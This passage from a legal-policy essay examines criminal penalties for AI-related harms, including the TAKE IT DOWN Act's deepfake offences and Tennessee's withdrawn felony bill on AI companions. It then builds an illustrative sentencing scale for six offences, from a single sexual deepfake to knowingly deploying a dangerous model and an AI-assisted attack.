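This is a good argument for creating an offence but a weaker one for a long sentence. Most people learn that something is a crime without learning the maximum sentence, so a legislature sends much of its message through the criminal label, the conviction and the publicity around a few prosecutions. Raising the maximum from two years to seven might add something, but anyone who proposes it should have a reason to think the public would notice.

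### Testing the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The history of the TAKE IT DOWN Act partly resembles a cascade. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, by Miers, recounts that in October 2023 classmates used "nudify" tools to make fake explicit images of two high school students, whose families called for a federal law at a hearing the following June. The Senate passed the bill in February 2025 without a recorded vote against it. CyberScoop reported that only two members of the House opposed it, despite objections from digital rights groups.

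But the maximum penalties for forgeries aren't higher than those for real images, as they would be in an overreaction. Publishing a forgery has the same maximum as publishing a real image, and threatening to publish a forgery has a lower maximum than threatening to publish a real image. The two-year maximum for publishing a damaging forgery is also in line with other federal offences. Secretly photographing someone naked on federal property brings at most one year, and cyberstalking normally brings up to five.

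Public ratings, as far as Kugler and Pace measured them, support the same conclusion. We can't learn anything from imposed sentences yet, because Strahler's 15 years covered much more than the forgeries. The timing isn't very suspicious either, since the conduct had been spreading for more than seven years before Congress acted. The Act's prison terms pass the test, and they may well be too low for the worst cases with adult victims.

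Miers accepts that the harm is serious but calls the Act a weapon of mass censorship. Congress didn't define "humiliate" or "harass" in the intent requirement for images of minors, so Miers worries that a parent who posted a family bath photograph with a mocking caption could face a felony charge. Miers also objects that people can ask a website to remove an image without swearing that the request is true.

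Those complaints are about whom the law reaches. A penalty can be right for the conduct lawmakers had in mind and still fall on people who did nothing of the kind. Narrower definitions would fix that, whereas a lower maximum penalty would mainly help people who set out to humiliate someone.

### Tennessee's bill on AI companions

Tennessee came close to a much clearer case of expressive overreaction. Reports, some involving children, had linked chatbot conversations to delusions, isolation and suicide. In December 2025, Senator Becky Massey filed the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), which would have made it a crime to knowingly train AI for any of eight purposes. These included encouraging suicide or homicide, posing as a licensed health professional, providing emotional support, acting as a companion, and simulating a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms.

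Every violation would have been a Class A felony, the most serious class in Tennessee, whether or not anyone was harmed. People who suffered from a violation could also have sued for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus punitive damages. The table compares the proposed prison terms with existing Tennessee offences.

| Conduct | Class | Statutory range |
|---|---|---|
| Second-degree murder | A | 15–60 years |
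| Training AI to encourage suicide (proposed) | A | 15–60 years |
| Training AI to provide emotional support (proposed) | A | 15–60 years |
| Voluntary manslaughter | C | 3–15 years |
| Assisting a suicide | D | 2–12 years |

The maximum sentence for helping someone die would have been shorter than the minimum for training a chatbot to comfort people. Comforting people without AI is not a crime. An extra penalty might be defensible for deliberately training a model to push thousands of users towards suicide, because so many people would be at risk, but no similar reason could justify the same penalty for training a model to sound friendly.

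The drafting made this worse because the bill exempted customer service bots, some video game characters and voice assistants only from its definition of a "chatbot". The offence applied to any "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined far more broadly. Read literally, it would have covered a company that trained a navigation app to speak in a natural voice. The National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) observed that the bill would have turned routine features of almost every major chatbot into felonies.

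The bill's penalty was therefore far higher than the penalties for older equivalents, and the bill followed a run of vivid cases. There don't seem to be any ratings of how serious people consider the conduct, but TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) cites research finding that one in eight teenagers uses chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice, so many people evidently don't regard it as a grave wrong. As introduced, the bill was an expressive overreaction.

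The bill did not become law with the felony in it. On 23 April 2026 the Senate replaced the felony with an advisory council, and the House then replaced the council with a study, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*. The governor signed that version on 22 May, according to FastDemocracy. The law requires TACIR, a state research commission, to report by 31 January 2027. In the same session, legislators passed a separate law that bars chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, which directly addressed one of the eight purposes.

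Anyone who cites the bill as proof that American legislatures have overreacted to AI should mention how it ended. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, and a severe first draft can attract attention. Writing for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* and warned against moral panic. However, a count of bills measures how worried legislators are, and only the laws they pass affect anyone's sentence.

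### Safeguards

Tennessee's legislators corrected their bill without a formal procedure, but other legislatures may not correct theirs. The easiest safeguard would be to require a short comparison of each new criminal penalty with existing ones. The comparison would list the closest existing offences, their maximum penalties and the sentences courts typically impose. It must also include at least one offence from a different category, because people who see only similar offences tend to miss the largest anomalies. Legislative staff could prepare it in a few hours. Tennessee's staff already wrote three memos on what amended versions of the bill would cost.

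A comparison with the penalties for other crimes would make each legislator decide in public whether training a companion chatbot is as bad as murder. It can't stop a determined majority, and if sponsors wrote the comparison themselves, they would choose examples that make their bill look reasonable.

Sentencing commissions have more time and better data, and their members don't have to win elections. Their main weakness is that legislatures can overrule them, as Congress did when it ordered the computer-use increase. Commissions also fail to act. The American commission left judges without a guideline for the TAKE IT DOWN Act's deepfake offence. Law360 reports that it also did not adopt a new guideline for the noneconomic harm that victims of white-collar crime suffer. That guideline might have helped with hacking, where the main harm is often a loss of privacy.

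Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a law after the case that prompted it has faded from the news. They suit penalty increases better than offences, because offenders still face the ordinary penalty when an increase lapses. If a legislature failed to renew an offence of publishing sexual deepfakes in time, the conduct would become legal wherever no other law prohibited it. Lawmakers may also renew by habit. Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to expire, sometimes with little debate. Renewal should therefore depend on published figures for how often courts used the increase and what sentences they imposed.

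Regular review can catch what the other safeguards miss if it covers increases that apply to nearly everyone as well as those that are rarely used. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) amended its guidelines to delete 26 sentencing adjustments that no court had applied in the previous five fiscal years, some of them dating from the first guidelines in 1987. This simplified the manual, but unused adjustments weren't lengthening anyone's sentence, as an increase that applies to nearly everyone does. A commission could review any increase that courts apply in fewer than 1 percent or more than 90 percent of eligible cases. Under that rule, the computer-use increase would have come up for review by 2010, and an AI enhancement might do so within a few years of its adoption.

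## A worked scale for six AI offences

A legislature can use existing offences to set new penalties as well as to check them. The scale below uses them to set penalties for six AI offences, from one forged image to a mass killing. Its low, middle and high points are real American sentences for three older crimes. Every other number is illustrative, so readers who disagree with one can change it and see how the scale changes.

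### Six cases in order

All six offenders are adults with no criminal record. The table lists the cases from least to most serious.

| Case | What the offender does | Harm or risk | Culpability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classmate deepfake | A 19-year-old student posts one sexual deepfake of an adult classmate in a group chat | One person humiliated, probably for months | Deliberate but impulsive |
| False statement | An executive approves a safety report that hides a test result showing expert-level help with a biological weapon | A slightly higher chance of mass death | Deliberate, with time to reflect |
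| $25 million fraud | A fraudster imitates a large firm's executives on a video call | A large loss spread across many shareholders | Planned, for profit |
| Deepfake service | A website operator sells sexual deepfakes of 5,000 adults | Thousands of people humiliated | Planned, for profit, repeated |
| Knowing deployment | An executive reads the same test result and releases the model without safeguards | A much higher chance of mass death | Knowing disregard for thousands of lives |
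| Attack | Someone uses AI in an attack that kills 500 people | 500 deaths | Intent to kill |

The attack is the worst offence because the offender meant to kill people and did. The knowing deployment comes next because, although nobody has died, the executive released the model knowing that thousands of people could die.

By the living-standard method, the fraud is less serious than its size suggests, because many shareholders each bear a small part of the loss. It still makes sense to count the full loss, which puts the fraud well above the two lowest-ranked cases.

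The student and the executive who approved the false report are harder to compare, because the student certainly hurt someone and the executive probably hurt nobody. The executive ranks higher here because the decision was deliberate and well informed, and it misled the people who could have prevented a disaster. Someone who thinks a crime needs a victim would reverse the order. The service and the fraud are also close, and their order depends on how one counts 5,000 victims.

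### Three anchors

A good anchor is an offence that courts sentence often and that has nothing to do with AI. The three anchors should come from different categories, so that the legislature doesn't compare offences only with others in the same category. Harassment, robbery and murder meet these conditions.

| Anchor | Usual statutory maximum | Median sentence | People sentenced |
|---|---|---|---|
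| Low: stalking or harassment | 5 years for cyberstalking | 12 months | 164 |
| Middle: robbery | 20 years | 90 months | 1,249 |
| High: murder | Life, or death for first-degree murder | 292 months | 405 |

The medians for robbery and murder are from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed by Type of Crime*, which covers fiscal year 2025 and counts a life sentence as 470 months. The harassment median covers only people with little or no criminal record and is from the Commission's *Sentence Length in Each Criminal History Category by Type of Crime*. For all harassment offenders, the median is 22 months.

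Fraud would be a poor anchor. The median sentence for the category that includes fraud, theft and embezzlement is also 12 months, but most of those cases involve modest sums, so the median is little help in sentencing someone who took $25 million.

News reports would be a worse source, because prosecutors tend to publicise their more serious cases. Logan Stanford of Shelby, Ohio, got 78 months for extremely violent threats to three women on social media, according to Richland Source's *Shelby man sentenced to 6 years in federal prison for cyberstalking* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man sentenced to more than 4 years in prison for cyberstalking* describes a man who got 51 months after threatening to distribute explicit images of men he targeted on dating apps. These sentences are roughly two to four times the median for all harassment offenders.

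The robbery anchor of 90 months is probably too high for a first offender, because the median covers people with long criminal records and some of the sentences include extra years for using a gun.

### Placing cases between the anchors

A legislature can place a case on the scale by asking how many times as much punishment the case deserves as the nearest anchor. The multipliers below are illustrative.

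| Case | Comparison | Deserved sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate deepfake | 0.75 × harassment | 9 months |
| False statement | 2 × harassment | 24 months |
| $25 million fraud | 0.75 × robbery | 68 months |
| Knowing deployment | 1.5 × robbery | 135 months |
| Attack | Above murder | Life |

The student gets less than a typical harasser because he acted once, while harassers usually persist and often make threats. The executive who approved the false report gets 24 months, equal to the maximum for a false statement under the Clean Water Act. That seems reasonable, since the lie hides a danger that threatens far more people than most pollution does.

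The fraudster gets less than a robber because he frightened nobody. His 68 months are just below the 70 to 87 the federal guideline recommends for a $25 million loss, but about half of what some well-known fraudsters received. Ramon Abbas, an Instagram celebrity known as Hushpuppi, got 135 months for conspiring to launder money from online scams, and an accomplice got 140, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian Man Sentenced to Over 11 Years in Federal Prison*. The department's *Nigerian Man Sentenced to 11 Years in Prison for Money Laundering* reports a similar sentence for a man who organised the withdrawal of more than $6.5 million from email scams.

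Those cases don't show that 68 months is too low for a single fraud, because Abbas took part in several schemes. One was to launder about $14.7 million that thieves tried to take from a Maltese bank. Prosecutors said he had admitted conspiring to launder more than $300 million within 18 months, though much of that money never materialised.

The closest existing offence to the knowing deployment is knowing endangerment under the Clean Water Act, which has a recommended sentence of 51 to 63 months for a first offender even if only one person was in danger. Endangering thousands of people deserves much more than that, but still less than half the typical sentence for murder, because the executive didn't want anyone to die.

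For the two risk offences, each tenfold increase in the added chance of disaster multiplies the deserved sentence by 1.2, and each tenfold decrease divides it by 1.2. The effect is deliberately small because a court can establish what the executive knew much more reliably than it can estimate the probability of disaster.

### How repeated acts add up

If each deepfake deserves nine months, adding the sentences together gives the service operator 3,750 years. The Sentencing Council's *Totality guideline revision, Consultation response* warns judges in England and Wales that adding up single sentences usually can't produce a just and proportionate total. The Council wants them to consider the overall harm and culpability instead.

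A Georgia court convicted a man on 118 counts after he used AI to turn images of minors into sexual abuse material. *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors* (Croft, 2026) reports that there were more than 150 victims and that he got 40 years in prison. That is about four months per count, yet the total is well above the federal median for murder. This doesn't make Georgia's law incoherent, since the state can punish murder with life imprisonment, and sexual images of children are graver than those of adults. But at a few months per victim, the total can exceed the sentence for a killing long before there are 5,000 victims.

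The federal guidelines have the opposite problem, because the new rule for multiple counts stops adding levels at six. That rule covers harassment and blackmail. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's amendments put obscenity and fraud on a different list, and for those offences the judge applies the guideline once to all of the conduct together. The federal deepfake offence has no guideline of its own, so a judge who compares it with harassment will count victims up to six, while one who compares it with obscenity won't count them separately.

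The new rule also doesn't account for how serious each extra count is. Resch explains that under the old rule, a count far less serious than the worst one added nothing.

A better rule would let the sentence keep rising towards a ceiling that it never reaches:

sentence in months = 120 − 111 × n^(−0.1)

Here n is the number of people depicted, and a person counts again each time the offender publishes images of them on a separate occasion. When n is 1, the formula gives 120 − 111, or nine months. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the sentence approaches 120 months. A batch of images of one person posted together counts once, but the judge can go above nine months if the batch is large.

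| People depicted | Simple addition | Federal range if the harassment guideline applies | Ceiling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 10–16 months | 9 months |
| 6 | 54 months | 24–30 months | 27 months |
| 100 | 75 years | 24–30 months | 50 months |
| 1,000 | 750 years | 24–30 months | 64 months |
| 5,000 | 3,750 years | 24–30 months | 73 months |
| 1 million | 750,000 years | 24–30 months | 92 months |

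At six victims, the ceiling rule and the federal range agree. Above six, only the ceiling rule keeps increasing the sentence without exceeding the one for murder. The service's operator gets 73 months, slightly more than the fraudster. This assumes that the operator's profit motive, which adds to the blame, roughly cancels out the fact that some customers never share their images.

The ten-year ceiling reflects a moral judgement that no number of humiliations is as bad as a deliberate killing, and isn't a result of the formula. It applies only to forging images of adults, so it wouldn't limit the sentence for someone like Strahler, who also threatened rape and made sexual images of children. Cole reports that Strahler's devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI.

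### Adjusting for detection

The sentences so far are upper limits set by what each offender deserves, so deterrence can lower them but not raise them. The sentence that deterrence would require is the harm divided by the chance of getting caught, converted into prison time at $10,000 a month, as in the earlier examples. The table assumes that the offenders have no money to pay a fine. Its harms and detection rates are illustrative, and the figures for the two risk offences are expected harms from a $10 billion disaster.

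| Case | Harm | Chance of getting caught | Months for deterrence | Months deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classmate deepfake | $30,000 | 60% | 5 | 9 |
| False statement | $500,000 | 25% | 200 | 24 |
| $25 million fraud | $25 million | 10% | 25,000 | 68 |
| Deepfake service | $150 million | 10% | 150,000 | 73 |
| Knowing deployment | $10 million | 50% | 2,000 | 135 |

Only the student's sentence falls, from nine months to five, because classmates can easily tell the police who posted the image. If he had forged images of more people, the formula would add five months for each of them up to the fifth. From the sixth onwards, the deserved sentence would be lower than the formula's figure, so it would set the limit.

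For the other four offences, deterrence alone would require a much longer prison sentence than the offender deserves. The state has to make up the difference by catching more offenders, recovering the money or stopping the conduct early.

The scale never uses a low result from this formula to reduce the sentences for the two risk offences. If the chance of disaster were a hundred times smaller, the formula would give 20 months for the knowing deployment instead of 2,000. A court shouldn't shorten or lengthen a sentence because of an estimate that nobody can check.

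### The finished scale

For each of the six cases, the table gives the usual sentence for similar cases, the maximum for a worse version, and a separate penalty for any company involved. All figures are illustrative, and company fines are in days of revenue.

| Case | Person: usual sentence | Person: maximum | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classmate deepfake | 5 months | 2 years | None involved |
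| False statement | 24 months | 5 years | 7 days, up to 26 |
| $25 million fraud | 68 months | 10 years | If one took part, 15 days and repayment |
| Deepfake service | 73 months | 10 years | 15 days, loss of all proceeds, closure of the service |
| Knowing deployment | 135 months | 20 years | 26 days, up to 55, and suspension until the model is safe |
| Attack | Life | Life | Dissolution, if it knowingly took part |

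For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the fine would be about $960 million for the false statement and about $3.6 billion for the knowing deployment. The fine for the false statement is seven days' revenue, on the assumption that hiding the test result let the company release its model about a week earlier. A developer whose model the attacker misused isn't guilty of the attack, but it could be guilty of one of the two risk offences if it hid or ignored the danger.

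These fines are far above those in the federal sentencing guidelines for companies. The highest starting fine in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's amended table is $200 million, about a day and a half of this developer's revenue. Judges can start from the company's gain or the victims' loss instead if either is higher, and they then adjust the starting fine for culpability.

### Four tests on the scale and on current law

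The next table compares the scale's maximum sentences for individuals with those in current American law, using SB 53 for catastrophic risk.

| Case | Scale | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Classmate deepfake | 2 years | 2 years |
| False statement | 5 years | No prison under SB 53 |
| $25 million fraud | 10 years | 20 years per count |
| Deepfake service | 10 years | 2 years per count, if the operator publishes the images |
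| Knowing deployment | 20 years | No prison under SB 53 |
| Attack | Life | Life, or death for first-degree murder |

The scale ranks worse offences above lesser ones, though the five-month gap between the fraud and the service is too small to mean much. Current law ranks them badly. The student can go to prison, but neither executive can under SB 53, although prosecutors might charge them with fraud if they also misled investors. The service operator may also avoid prison if a court decides that sending an image only to the customer who ordered it isn't publishing. Prosecutors would then have to show that the operator helped customers who published the images themselves.

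The scale never raises a sentence because the offender used AI. A fraudster who took $25 million with a forged letter would get the same 68 months as one who used AI. Current law lacks this parity because it sets a lower maximum sentence for threats that use forged images than for threats that use real ones.

The case of David Sanchez, who used a streamer's cloned voice to take about $260,000, shows another failure. If the scale's fraud sentence shrinks with the loss at the federal guideline's rate (an exponent of 0.28), his fraud deserves about 19 months. The judge chose a similar 23 months for the fraud, but the fixed sentence for identity theft added another 24. The deepfake offence has no equivalent fixed sentence.

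Current law does better than one might expect on *spacing*. The maximum sentence for wire fraud is ten times the maximum for publishing a sexual deepfake, and on the scale a $25 million fraud deserves about seven and a half times as much prison as the classmate deepfake, so the statutory gap roughly suits a fraud of that size. It doesn't suit the theft of $150,000 from a pensioner, which by the same method deserves about 16 months before any increase for the victim's age, less than twice as much as the deepfake. SB 53 sets the same $1 million maximum for a late report and a knowing lie, so it has no spacing between them.

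The scale has its own spacing problem at the top. If life counts as 470 months, the sentence for killing 500 people is only about three and a half times as long as the sentence for the knowing deployment. Hardly anyone thinks the difference in seriousness is that small, but prison terms can't go much higher.

*Increment* is the scale's weakest point. An attacker who kills 50,000 people gets the same sentence as one who kills 500. The ceiling rule technically passes, because every victim adds to the sentence, but the operator's 5,001st victim adds only about 40 minutes. Taking the money earned from each image would do more to discourage the next sale. Current law fails *Increment* in more places. The recommended sentence stops rising after six counts if the harassment guideline applies, and after $750 million in a fraud case. SB 53's maximum for each violation doesn't rise with the danger.

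### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the usual sentences. All figures are in months, and sentences of 470 or more appear as life.

| Case | Original scale | Disaster 100 times less likely | Disaster 100 times more likely | Desert alone | Deterrence alone | Large-fraud anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classmate deepfake | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
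| False statement | 24 | 17 | 35 | 24 | 200 | 24 |
| $25 million fraud | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | Life | 135 |
| Deepfake service | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 | Life | 141 |
| Knowing deployment | 135 | 94 | 194 | 135 | Life | 270 |
| Attack | Life | Life | Life | Life | Life | Life |

The sentences for the two risk offences rise by about 44 percent if the disaster is a hundred times more likely and fall by about 30 percent if it is a hundred times less likely. The order stays the same in both cases because the scale gives probability little weight. If sentences followed expected harm instead, the same changes would multiply or divide them by a hundred, and the knowing deployment could rank anywhere from below the fraud to above the service.

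Giving desert priority makes almost no difference, because desert already sets the limits. Giving priority to deterrence instead would mean the same sentence for the fraudster, the service operator and the executive who deployed the model as for a mass murderer. The scale would then lose its marginal deterrence, because none of them would face a heavier sentence for committing a worse crime.

Deterrence has the opposite effect for companies. If the disaster would do $10 billion in damage, dividing the expected harm by the chance of detection gives a fine of $2 million for the false statement and $20 million for the knowing deployment, less than 1 percent of the fines on the scale. For a $1 trillion disaster, the fines rise to $200 million and $2 billion. Fines measured in days of revenue are therefore harder to defend than the prison terms and need a separate justification, such as the company's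 gain or the blame a fine should convey.

The last column replaces robbery with the 135 months that Abbas received, treating that as the right sentence for the $25 million fraud. This doubles every penalty in the middle of the scale, including the ceiling for deepfakes. The executive who deployed the model gets 270 months, nearly as much as a typical murderer, which suggests that the anchor is too high. A lower anchor distorts the scale less. Replacing robbery with manslaughter, which has a median sentence of 71 months, cuts the fraud to 53 months, the service to 58 and the knowing deployment to 107, but keeps them in the same order.

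Changing the low anchor can reverse a ranking. A legislature might decide that a false safety report resembles an environmental or a food and drug offence more than it resembles harassment. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the median sentence for both environmental offences and food and drug offences was zero months in fiscal year 2025. Doubling that anchor still gives zero, so the executive would avoid prison and rank below the student. These offences are a poor comparison because many of them were probably much less serious than concealing a risk of mass death. But the sentences show that courts rarely impose long prison terms for breaking safety rules.

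The attack stays at the top through all these changes, although it ties with three other offences if deterrence alone sets the sentences. The classmate deepfake and the false statement always rank below the other four. A legislature can be fairly confident about those rankings even if it rejects most of the numbers.

The order of the bottom two offences depends on whether lying about a danger is more like harassing someone or more like breaking a safety rule. The order of the fraud and the service depends on how the scale counts multiple victims. For example, lowering the ceiling from 120 months to 100 reduces the penalty for the service to 61 months, which puts it below the fraud.

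The knowing deployment ranks above both of them only if deterrence isn't allowed to raise sentences above what offenders deserve. Without that limit, the formula gives the service operator 75 times as much prison as the executive, because it counts 5,000 certain humiliations at full value and a disaster that could kill thousands at a thousandth of its value.
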